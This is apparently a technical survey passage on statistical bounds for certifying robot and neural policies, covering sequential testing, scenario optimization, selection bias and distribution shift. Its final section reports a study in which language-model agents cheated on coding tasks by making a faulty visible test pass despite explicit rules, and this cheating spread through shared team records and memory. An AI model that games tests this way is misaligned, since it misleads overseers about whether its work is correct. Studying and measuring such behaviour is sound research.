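Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in six of seven published methods for a related problem, in which the tester estimates the probability of every transition. All six methods repeat the calculation until the interval is narrow enough and use the full error allowance each time. The mistake may do little damage in practice, since the researchers could not find a case in which the programs based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail. That inequality gives intervals loose enough to absorb the error, a protection that a program with tighter intervals would lose.

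One sound way for a tester to look early is to divide the allowed error δ among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives look number n a share of 6δ/(π²n²), so the shares total at most δ however many looks there are. With a look every 1,000 episodes, the third look's share is about 0.34%, and 3,000 clean episodes give a bound of 0.0019 instead of the 0.0010 from a single look. With a look after every episode, the bound would be 0.0065.

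Some schedules prevent the intervals from ever shrinking to zero. Kueffner and colleagues show that this happens when the allowance is halved at evenly spaced looks, because the allowance then falls as fast as the evidence accumulates. With a look every 1,000 episodes, the bound would stay above about 0.0007 even if no episode ever failed.

These schedules treat each look as if it were a new experiment, although successive looks share most of their data. A *confidence sequence* uses that overlap to give intervals that are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The betting bounds for robot trials are confidence sequences. In experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, their program with confidence sequences needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

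### Errors in existing tools

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the default methods of current tools. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever the true value is. Of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method. Of the ten that calculate the number of runs needed for a given precision, only two did, and both used the loose Hoeffding-type bound.

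A common mistake is to use the textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution, whose width depends on the observed variation. A test with no failures has no variation, so the interval runs from zero to zero and implies that the policy never fails, even if the test had only three episodes. When failures are rare, a tool that stops sampling as soon as the interval is narrow enough can stop before it observes one.

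Budde and colleagues demonstrated the problem for average rewards with a system whose average comes entirely from a rare outcome. Intervals computed from 500 runs at a nominal confidence of 95% contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most of the samples did not include the rare outcome.

Another fault is to apply the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The interval is sound for a fixed number of runs, but using it this way is another case of peeking. Budde and colleagues recommend first calculating the number of runs needed for the worst possible p, then using the interval once. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 9,701 runs this way, compared with 18,445 for the Hoeffding-type bound. A tester can reduce the number of runs further with two stages, using part of the error allowance for a rough estimate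 and the rest for a final test sized from that estimate.

### Systems with open choices

All these rules assume that the system has a single failure probability. Suppose a model lets a robot take either of two corridors, and collisions occur in 1% of runs through the first and 0.01% of runs through the second. Until something determines which corridor the robot takes, its failure probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. Computer scientists call such open choices *nondeterminism*. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state.

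A policy specifies how the agent chooses. Other unresolved choices, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the road, still need probabilities before sampling makes sense.

Probabilistic model checking can calculate the highest and lowest failure probabilities over all policies. Many statistical tools instead choose uniformly at random among the available actions, so they test a policy that nobody intends to use. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) notes that on its simulated race tracks, a random driver would reach the goal less than 10% of the time unless it started right next to the finish.

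Henriques and colleagues search for the policy that makes the bad event most likely. Their program starts with random choices, samples runs, and raises the probability of choices that often led to the bad event. After several rounds, it fixes the resulting policy and tests it with ordinary statistical model checking. If the bad event is too frequent, the policy is a counterexample that engineers can study. Otherwise, a worse policy may still exist, which repeated searches make less likely but cannot rule out.

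*Lightweight strategy sampling* uses less memory because it doesn't store a table of choices. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, represent an entire policy by a 32-bit number. In each state, the program combines this number with a description of the state, scrambles the result with a hash function and uses it to select an action. The same number therefore always selects the same action in the same state. The paper uses this method to find good trade-offs between several goals, such as a satellite's usefulness and its battery charge.

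There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, but a system with only 100 states and two actions in each has about 10^30 policies. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the performance they report is achievable. The sample may have missed a better policy, and estimating the chance that it did would require knowing how common good policies are.

A tester who checks many policies must also correct for how many there are. Suppose the tester samples 1,000 policies, runs 3,000 episodes of each and wants all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. The 5% chance of error must then be split among the 1,000 bounds, which leaves 0.005% for each. For a policy with no failures in its 3,000 episodes, this raises the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.0010 to 0.0033.

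### Checking a neural policy on Racetrack

Engineers who already have a trained policy do not need to search for one. Gros and colleagues use the neural network to make every choice in the Markov decision process and sample the resulting runs, a method they call *deep statistical model checking*. It works with networks of any size and does not examine their internals. If the network picks an action that is not available in the current state, the run stalls, and the checker can report this as a defect.

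They tested the method on Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid from a start line to a goal without hitting a wall. At each step, the network picks one of nine changes to the car's velocity. The road is slippery, so the change has a 20% chance of having no effect. The checker estimated the probability of crashing, or of reaching the goal, for each square where a car could start at rest. They required each estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence.

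Crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three tracks but exceeded 0.5 over large areas of the other two. An average over all starting squares would have hidden the difference between safe and dangerous areas of the same track. The 95% confidence level applies to each square separately, so on a map with hundreds of squares some estimates may be off by more than 0.01.

The maps also showed defects that the training scores did not. On one track, the average score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. Meanwhile, the probability of reaching the goal improved overall but fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. An engineer who relied on the score would have chosen the later network and missed this drop. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always trained from the start line found the lower route first and never learned to drive in the upper part.

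In a stress test, Gros and colleagues raised the chance that an action fails from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. For comparison, they used probabilistic model checking to calculate the best that any policy could achieve on the more slippery road. The network matched that optimum only near the goal. Elsewhere, much of the loss came from the network rather than the road, which sampling the network alone could not have shown.

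To see how computing time grows with the size of the model, they enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting square barely increased, and the time per square grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because runs became longer. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the network. Networks that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed needed few runs, while those in between needed more because their results varied more. Checking every square still took a lot of computing time, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 processor hours.

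A precision of 0.01 is enough to find areas where the car crashes half the time, but it cannot show that a policy meets a ceiling of 0.001. Racetrack is also far simpler than driving, because the car is alone on the track and the policy receives its exact position and speed.

The method requires an executable model of the environment. Gros and colleagues wrote theirs in JANI, a format that several model checkers support. Their model specifies the track, the effect of each action, the probability that an action fails and the test for a collision. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method can treat the network as a black box, but not the decision problem. An ordinary simulator would be enough to count crashes, but the formal model can also be used to calculate the best possible policy for comparison, at least when the model is small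 enough to enumerate.

In these experiments, the network receives the model's state, such as position and velocity. A real car's network receives camera images, so the model would need a component that turns each state into a realistic image. Gros and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Properties without a time limit

Younes and Simmons allowed only formulas with a time limit, such as the 1,000 steps for the delivery robot. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha later extended the method to formulas without one in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*. An example is "no collision until the robot reaches the goal, however long that takes". But if the robot has neither collided nor arrived after a million steps, the monitor still needs a rule for whether to continue the run.

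Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin that is tossed forever. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss, and 0 otherwise. Even after a million tails in a row, we cannot tell whether heads is impossible or very rare. In the same way, a single unseen transition in a robot's environment could change the probability of an eventual collision from 0 to 1.

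Testers can get around this only with information that the runs do not contain. If they know which transitions are possible, they can identify states from which the goal is unreachable and end a run when it enters one. If they also know a minimum probability for every possible transition, they can take enough samples to make it unlikely that they have missed one. According to Budde and colleagues, most standard test models avoid the problem because their runs end in a single state that the system never leaves, which a simulator can easily recognize. A robot that patrols a warehouse indefinitely has no such state.

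General guarantees from this kind of information can be far too weak to use. Budde and colleagues calculated how long runs might have to be to estimate the average cost of reaching a goal. For a model with only five states and no transition probability below 0.05, their formula requires more than 100 million blocks of five steps. Wang and colleagues instead look for a suitable cut-off during the test. They check the property and its negation together, lengthening the runs until one has enough support.

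The unlimited property is also the wrong requirement for many machines. A robot that fails with probability 0.001 in each 1,000-step episode, independently of the other episodes, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand episodes and will almost certainly fail if it runs forever. "No collision ever" is therefore false for this robot, however carefully it is tested. A buyer can instead set the time limit to the planned period of use.

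## The scenario approach and reuse of test episodes

The bounds for fixed tests assume that the tester settled on a policy before running the test episodes. But engineers often adjust a policy until it passes a set of episodes and then report its result on the same set.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop for people, and an engineer can set the distance at which it starts to brake. Longer distances are safer but slow the robot down. The warehouse has ten aisles, each with its own setting. The engineer records 300 episodes in each aisle, works out the braking distance each one required, and sets each aisle to the largest distance from its own episodes. The tuned robot then passes all 3,000 episodes.

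A new episode ends in a collision if it requires more distance than all 300 recorded episodes from its aisle. Since all 301 episodes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the most demanding, so the tuned robot fails in 1 of 301 new episodes on average, or about 0.33%. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.1%, and about 99.9% of engineers who followed this procedure would report a bound that is too low.

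Episodes without failures are evidence that a fixed policy is safe, because an unsafe policy would probably have failed in some of them. The tuned robot could not have failed in any, because the engineer chose the distances to prevent that. The scenario approach gives a correct bound for policies tuned this way, and if the policy is simple enough, it needs no new episodes.

### Scenario programs

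A *scenario* is everything random in an episode, such as the starting position, the movements of people and the sensor noise. Separating the scenario from the policy lets an engineer ask how a different policy would have done under the same conditions. In a simulator, the engineer can find out by replaying the same random numbers, but a physical robot usually cannot repeat an episode exactly.

A *scenario program* chooses values for d decision variables that minimize an objective and satisfy one constraint for each sampled scenario. In the warehouse, the decision variables are the ten braking distances and the objective is their sum. Each scenario sets a minimum braking distance for its aisle. The solution *violates* a new scenario if it does not satisfy that scenario's constraint, and the probability of this is the solution's *violation probability* V. Here a violation is a collision, so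 V is the failure probability of the tuned policy. V varies from sample to sample because another 3,000 scenarios would give different distances.

A *support constraint* is one whose removal would change the solution. Only the most demanding episode in each aisle has this property, so the warehouse has ten support constraints among 3,000. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, illustrate the idea with points scattered on a plane. The narrowest strip that contains all the points and the smallest circle around them each take three numbers to describe. Three of the points determine the strip, but two can be enough to determine the circle if they lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

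The number of support constraints never exceeds d if the program is *convex*. In a convex program, if two choices of the variables satisfy a constraint, so does every choice on the straight line between them. The cost along that line is also never higher than a linear interpolation between the costs at its two ends. The warehouse program is convex because any distance between two safe distances is also safe.

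### The Campi–Garatti bound

For a convex program with a unique solution and N independent scenarios, Campi and Garatti prove that:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted error rate δ and solving for ε gives the bound, which holds for any distribution of scenarios. If the program always has exactly d support constraints, the two sides are equal, so no better bound can hold for all convex programs with d variables.

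With d = 1, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, as in the zero-failure bound. An engineer who sets a single braking distance for the whole warehouse can therefore tune it on 3,000 episodes and still report a bound of 0.001. For larger d, the sum is the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N episodes. This gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a fixed policy that failed d − 1 times, so tuning ten distances raises the bound as much as nine failures would.

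| Decision variables d | 95% upper bound from 3,000 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.0052 | about 15,700 |
| 100 | 0.039 | about 117,000 |

Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra scenarios. Campi and Garatti calculate sample sizes for an error rate of one in 100,000. With ten variables and a bound of 0.001, this requires 29,513 scenarios, less than twice as many as an error rate of one in 20 (95% confidence). For a bound of 0.01 at the one-in-100,000 error rate, their theorem reduced the number of scenarios required from 8,675 in earlier work to 2,942.

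The proof relies on symmetry. Take a program with one variable and m scenarios, exactly one of which determines the solution. Each scenario is equally likely to be that one, so its chance is 1/m. We can also calculate this chance in another way. A scenario determines the solution if the solution based on it alone satisfies the other m − 1 scenarios. If that solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−1). The average of (1 − v)^(m−1) must therefore be 1/m for every m, which is true only if v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

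With d variables, each of the C(m, d) groups of d scenarios among m is equally likely to determine the solution. The average of (1 − v)^(m−d) must therefore be 1/C(m, d), which forces the probability that v is at most α to be α^d. For each group of d among the N scenarios, Campi and Garatti then calculate the probability that the group both determines the solution and gives it a violation probability above ε. Adding these probabilities over all groups gives the binomial sum. They then show that when a program has fewer support constraints, its solution is no more likely to have a violation probability above ε.

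### Discarding scenarios and counting support constraints

A single unusual episode can determine the solution. If someone once dived in front of the robot, the braking distance for that aisle may be so long that the robot hardly moves. The engineer may discard that scenario but must then accept a higher bound. If the whole warehouse uses one braking distance, discarding the three most demanding of 3,000 scenarios raises the bound from 0.0010 to 0.0026, the same increase that three failures would cause for a fixed policy.

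With several variables, the engineer can choose among many sets of scenarios to discard, and the standard formula multiplies the error probability by a factor that allows for this choice. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) shows that the formula is not tight. It gives a better bound for a procedure that solves a series of programs and, after each one, removes at least all the scenarios that determine the solution.

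The Campi–Garatti bound depends on d even if the sample has few support constraints. Suppose the manufacturer's minimum braking distance is enough for every recorded episode in seven of the ten aisles. Only three episodes then determine the solution, but the bound still uses d = 10.

The *wait-and-judge* method solves the program first and then counts the solution's *complexity* k, the smallest number of scenarios that would lead to the same solution by themselves. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for such programs, state the bound as ε = 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies:

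(δ/N) · Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summed from i = k to N − 1

For 3,000 scenarios at 95% confidence, a complexity of three gives a bound of 0.0036, compared with 0.0052 for the bound based on d. A complexity of ten gives about 0.007, which is worse than the bound based on d. The complexity formula has to hold for any observed complexity and does not use d.

Since k is known only after the program is solved, an engineer cannot use the method to decide in advance how many scenarios to collect. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) starts with a guess for k, solves the program with freshly drawn scenarios and then counts to find the actual value. If the complexity turns out to be low, the engineer also has room to discard a few troublesome scenarios. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) gives a bound for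 every combination of the number of support constraints and the number of discarded scenarios. Engineers can calculate these bounds beforehand and store them in a table.

### Why the weights of a neural network do not count as d

The theorem does not apply to a neural policy at any sample size, because the program is not convex. For example, one network may steer left around an obstacle and another may steer right. Both avoid a collision, but a network with the average of their adjustable numbers, or weights, may drive straight into the obstacle. Even if the theorem did apply, with d equal to the number of weights, a small policy with 10,000 weights would need about ten million scenarios for a bound of 0.001.

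Without convexity, d no longer limits the number of support constraints. Suppose a robot's only setting is how long it waits before crossing a corridor. In each recorded scenario, a passing forklift blocks the crossing for two seconds. If these two-second periods together cover the whole first minute, the shortest safe wait is at least a minute. Ruling out all the shorter waits takes at least 30 scenarios, although the program has only one variable.

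One way to avoid the assumption is to count candidate policies instead of variables. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) shows that if n candidates are tested on at least ln(n/δ)/ε scenarios, then with confidence 1 − δ, every candidate that passes them all has a failure probability of at most ε. The required number of scenarios grows only logarithmically with n, so choosing among a million candidates takes about 16,800 scenarios for a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence. But a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible versions, for which the same formula requires about 222 million scenarios.

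The wait-and-judge method can use far fewer scenarios. According to *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025), its newer form needs no additional assumptions about the problem or the algorithm, so it covers non-convex programs. For a neural policy, k is the number of training scenarios that would be enough on their own to produce exactly the same network. If 50 out of 3,000 were enough and the network passed all the others, the bound would be about 0.025.

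In ordinary training, nearly every episode changes the weights slightly, so k is close to N and the bound is close to 1. Finding k can also be impractical, because the computation typically grows exponentially with the number of scenarios, as *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes.

### Fresh episodes after training

The usual solution for neural policies is to finish training, freeze the policy and test it on new episodes. Because the policy is fixed before the test, 2,995 clean episodes again give a bound of 0.001, regardless of the network's size or training method.

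For a small convex program, reusing the tuning scenarios can take fewer scenarios in total than running a fresh test. With about 15,700 scenarios, the warehouse engineer can tune the ten distances on all of them and be sure of a bound of 0.001. If the engineer instead tunes on about 12,700 and keeps 2,995 for a fresh test, the test gives the same bound only if it is clean. That requires the most demanding scenario in each of the ten aisles to be among those used for tuning. Each has an 81% chance of being there, so the chance that all ten are there is only about 12%.

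*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the two kinds of evidence: the number of support constraints and the result on scenarios not used in the design. The wait-and-judge method alone cannot make good use of those additional scenarios.

### Choosing the best of several policies

Even fresh test episodes can mislead if the tester uses them to choose a policy. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies. A tester runs a new set of episodes for each policy, computes a bound from each set and picks the policy with the lowest bound. The policies are identical, so the tester has only picked the luckiest set of episodes.

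Suppose the 100 policies each fail with probability just above 0.001, and each is tested on 3,000 episodes. Each policy has about a 5% chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one policy has one is more than 99%. The tester would almost always report a bound that is too low.

Vincent and colleagues prove that if m separate bounds each hold with confidence 1 − δ, the lowest bound holds with confidence at least (1 − δ)^m. For 100 policies and δ = 0.05, that is 0.6%. If one policy is so much better than the others that the tester would choose it whichever episodes were sampled, the confidence stays at 95%, but the tester cannot assume such a gap without knowing the policies' true performance.

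The *Šidák correction* compensates by giving each bound a smaller error rate:

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For 100 policies and an overall error rate of 5%, each bound may be wrong only 0.051% of the time. A policy with no failures in 3,000 episodes then gets a bound of 0.0025 instead of 0.0010. This calculation requires separate episodes for each policy. If the tester runs all the policies on the same random scenarios, the results are no longer independent, and the tester has to use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, δ/m, which here gives 0.05% and practically the same bound.

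Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on 20 plans for turning the egg in their simulated robot hand. They ran each plan 30 times and bounded its value at risk at level 0.7, with an allowed error rate of 20%. With these settings, the uncorrected bound is the 24th lowest of the 30 costs and the corrected bound is the 27th lowest. They repeated the selection 500 times. The uncorrected bound for the chosen plan was too low more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound stayed within the allowed error rate.

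Choosing a policy and certifying it on separate sets of episodes often takes fewer episodes in total. With the correction, each of 100 policies would need about 7,600 episodes to reach a bound of 0.001, or 760,000 in total. A tester could instead run 300 episodes of each policy, choose the best and run 2,995 new episodes of that policy alone. This takes about 33,000 episodes and needs no correction, although the chosen policy may fail the final test.

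### Training, testing and training again

If the final test finds a failure, engineers will want to retrain the policy and test it again. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) formalizes this cycle. Its method solves an optimization program with a modest number of scenarios, checks the solution on randomly drawn scenarios, and repeats both steps until a solution passes.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use such a loop for neural policies in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. They tested it on Cartpole, a cart that has to keep a pole upright, and on a quadrotor drone that has to fly to a given point and hover. An episode fails if the system exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum angle of the pole, or if its total reward falls below a minimum that the method sets for the policy.

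The method starts with a small region of initial states that a classical controller can handle safely according to a simplified model. It selects representative starting states from that region and adds random disturbances to form the first training scenarios. It then improves the network with an *evolution strategy*, which makes many random changes to the weights, compares the results and moves the weights in the direction that worked better. Training focuses mostly on the scenarios in which the current policy does worst.

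Once a policy passes all the training scenarios, the method tests it on new ones. If any fail, the method adds them to the training set, resumes training and later starts a new test from scratch. If none fail, it enlarges the region of starting states in one direction and repeats the process. When it cannot find a policy that passes for a larger region, it goes back to the last successful policy and tries another direction. The final result is a policy and a region for which, with 99% confidence, the failure probability is at most 1%.

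Curcio and colleagues compared the results with four policies trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Three of these had additional safety features. The table shows the percentage of episodes that broke a safety limit, from the original region and from the enlarged one:

| Policy | Cartpole, original | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
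|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-and-test loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC as a correction to a classical controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

A zero means only that the test found no violation, which supports the 1% ceiling. The loop also used far more computing power, so the comparison does not show which method is better with equal resources. The loop ran for about two and a half hours on up to 1,000 cores for Cartpole and about 14 hours for the quadrotor, while the SAC policies trained for about four and ten hours on a single core.

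The enlarged regions have 6.14 times the original volume for Cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. Cartpole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so both factors correspond to an average stretch of about 57% in each dimension.

The size of the quadrotor's region also affects what its certificate covers. The tests draw starting states uniformly from the region, and the original region makes up only about 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail from every starting state in the original region and still meet the 1% ceiling for the enlarged region. The policy also passed a separate test on the original region, which rules this out.

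Curcio and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical cart and drone, using a large fan to disturb them. The final policies completed the tasks, while the classical controller failed on the drone when the fan was on. Policies from the first stage of training did worse, even though they had passed the test for the original region. One failed to stabilize the cart, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The physical trials are too few to support a 1% upper limit on the probability of failure on hardware.

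### What repeated attempts do to the confidence

Each new test in the loop is another chance for a bad policy to pass. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes the algorithm behind the robot study. The algorithm uses the same ceiling and confidence level in every test, and its correctness proof considers only the last test. But the loop stops because that test was clean, so the last test is not a random pick from all the tests the loop ran.

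A fixed test needs 459 episodes without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a policy fails at most 1% of the time. Suppose each attempt used exactly that many episodes and every candidate policy failed slightly more than 1% of the time. Each attempt would then have about a 1% chance of passing a bad policy. The chance of at least one pass would be 18% within 20 attempts and 63% within 100, and a loop with no limit would eventually certify a bad policy. Training normally improves the candidates, so the real risk is probably lower, but the stated guarantee does not depend on that improvement.

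The actual tests have a larger safety margin. According to *SMC-ES*, a policy has to pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. A policy with a failure probability above 1% would do so less than 0.0044% of the time. Summed over repeated attempts, the chance that any such policy passes stays below 1% for about 230 attempts. The certificates are therefore sound for runs with fewer attempts, although the published proof does not establish this. The paper plots the number of tests in each run, so readers can apply the correction.

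A loop can also keep its confidence guarantee however many attempts it makes. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* gives attempt k an error allowance of 6δ/(π²k²), the same schedule that works for repeated looks at a single test. For a 1% ceiling at 99% confidence, the first attempt then needs 511 clean episodes, the tenth 971 and the hundredth 1,432. The 99% confidence covers every policy the loop accepts.

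Each attempt needs new test scenarios. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) also redraws the scenarios used for design, and its stated confidence covers all the samples in the run. In the robot study, the training set keeps growing, but each test draws new scenarios, which is enough for this correction.

The correction would take little work, and *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) has already adopted the same combination of evolution strategy and statistical tests.

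What such a loop proves is also easy to overstate. *SMC-ES* trained a simulated humanoid with a certificate that allows it to fall in up to 1% of episodes, but reports a guarantee that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". The same test is still useful for screening policies that other people have trained. Only six of 25 published policies for simulated walking robots passed it.

### Sampling whole environments

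In the warehouse example, all 3,000 episodes took place in one building, so the resulting bound applies only to new episodes in that building. A manufacturer who wants to sell the robot to other warehouses needs to test it in a sample of warehouses, because more episodes in the first building would not extend the bound to others.

Suppose the manufacturer picks 200 warehouses at random and runs 15 episodes in each. The total is again 3,000, but episodes in the same warehouse share its floor and layout, so they are not independent samples from the whole market. The manufacturer can instead treat each warehouse as one trial, which fails if any of its 15 episodes fails. If none of the 200 trials fails, then with 95% confidence the chance that a new warehouse produces a failure within 15 episodes is at most about 1.5%. If the manufacturer picks a new warehouse for every episode, the 3,000 episodes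 are independent, and if none fails, the upper bound on the chance of failure per episode is 0.001. But that bound is again only an average, here over warehouses.

In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) apply the scenario approach to such problems. In their models, unknown parameters such as the wind determine how likely each transition from one state to the next is. Each scenario is one set of parameter values, which defines a complete Markov decision process. They look for a single policy that maximizes the lowest success probability λ over the sampled scenarios. A model checker calculates the success probability in each scenario, so they do not have to estimate it from episodes.

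The guarantee then contains two probabilities. In one test, Rickard and colleagues sampled 200 wind conditions for a drone and found a policy with λ = 0.444. The scenario bound was 0.163 at 99.999% confidence, so in at least 83.7% of new wind conditions the drone should complete its task with probability 0.444 or more. Over all flights, this guarantees a success rate of only about 37% (0.837 × 0.444). When they tried the policy in newly drawn wind conditions, its success probability was below 0.444 in 9.5% of them, well under the bound of 16.3%.

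This bound comes from the number of support constraints, which are the sampled environments where the policy only just achieves λ. Rickard and colleagues also tried a simpler method that records the lowest and highest probability of every transition and plans for the worst combination. In a model with many transitions, almost every sampled environment supplies the extreme value for one of them, so the complexity is close to the sample size. This method's bound was 1, and therefore useless, in every benchmark except a toy model, even though the policies rarely fell short in new environments.

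An earlier method by Badings and colleagues (2022) has a much lower bound of 0.056 from the same number of environments. It calculates a separate policy for each environment, so λ is the only decision variable. The formula for d = 1 gives this value with 200 scenarios and an error rate of one in 100,000. But Rickard and colleagues point out that the bound only concerns whether a good enough policy exists for a new environment. The operator has to know the new environment's parameters to find that policy. When Rickard and colleagues supplied the method with parameters from a different random draw, the drone fell short of the promised success probability in about 75 to 80% of wind conditions.

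## The assumption that deployment resembles the test

Every bound so far describes new episodes from the same distribution as the test episodes. This includes the bounds that Vincent and colleagues call distribution-free, which means that a tester needs to know nothing about the distribution's shape. Their bound on the value at risk holds whether costs cluster around one value, fall into two separate groups or include rare extremes. But the test episodes must still come from the distribution that the bound describes, and a robot in use may face a different one.

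Vincent and colleagues require a simulator that "exactly represents the stochastic dynamics encountered during execution". They concede that this assumption and the i.i.d. assumption "will never exactly hold in practice".

Software testers express the same requirement as an *operational profile*, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A correct test, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), generates each case with the probability it has in operation, but nobody knows these probabilities yet for a new product.

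### Two warehouses that no test can tell apart

Suppose a manufacturer tests a delivery robot only on dry floors, but a fifth of its episodes in deployment take place on wet ones. The customer's warehouse could be warehouse A, where the robot brakes normally on wet floors, or warehouse B, where it slides and always hits something. On dry floors, the robot behaves identically in both.

Any series of test results is then equally likely in A and B, so a rule that turns test results into a bound will give the same bounds equally often in both. In B, at least 20% of episodes in use fail, so a rule that is correct there with 95% confidence must give a bound of 0.2 or more in at least 95% of tests. Even with three million dry episodes, it must then do the same in A, where the robot may never fail at all.

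The same argument applies to any condition that occurs in use but never in the test. Better statistics cannot remove the problem. The tester has to test on wet floors or use other evidence, such as measurements of how the tyres grip wet concrete.

### Where the difference comes from

A condition that is rarer in the test than in use weakens the guarantee less than one missing from the test. Suppose wet floors make up 1% of test episodes and 20% of episodes in use. If the overall failure probability in the test is at most 0.001, in the worst case all the failures happen on wet floors, where up to one episode in ten fails. The failure probability in use would then be up to 0.02, or 20 times the original bound. For cars, *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the conditions that may change.

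Different starting conditions can also make a system safer. Vincent and colleagues computed bounds for the simulated Half Cheetah at one level of randomness in its starting position, then changed that level. More randomness in deployment made the bounds wrong more often, while less randomness made them more reliable than guaranteed.

The dynamics can change too, even if every episode starts as it did in the test. Brakes wear out, and customers load the robot more heavily than the manufacturer expected. Moving from a simulator to a physical robot also changes the dynamics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes this difference as many smaller gaps and warns that a policy can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator. Training tends to make the gap worse because it favours any behaviour that scores well in simulation, even if it works only there.

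A software update changes the policy. Even if the update affects only a few decisions, the robot may reach places that the tested version never reached, where its decisions are untested. People can also respond to the robot. If pedestrians learn that it always stops, they may start to step in front of it. Someone who wants it to fail can choose the worst conditions.

### Agents that copy one another

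A tester who runs every agent alone never observes how agents affect each other. In deployment, agents often share code, records and messages, so one failure can lead to more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier language models.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by having its code return the wrong answer for that one input.

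Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so an upper bound on the cheating rate from agents tested alone would have been far too low for these teams.

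Catching the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Small changes to the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When the instructions said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

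Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted or rejected. One planted agent per network cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings, but warnings held it at 12%.

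On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. If these were independent trials, they would support an upper bound of about 0.001 on the chance that an agent cheats, which almost exactly matches the running example. But Vaid counts an agent again in every round, and agents in the same network see each other's work. The total fits four networks, each with 191 agents who were not planted, over four rounds. Only whole networks can count as independent, and four networks without cheating give an upper bound of 53% on the chance that a new network working on this same problem will contain a cheating agent.

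Memory can link episodes in the same way. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A tester who resets the agent before each episode therefore needs to know whether its users will reset it too.

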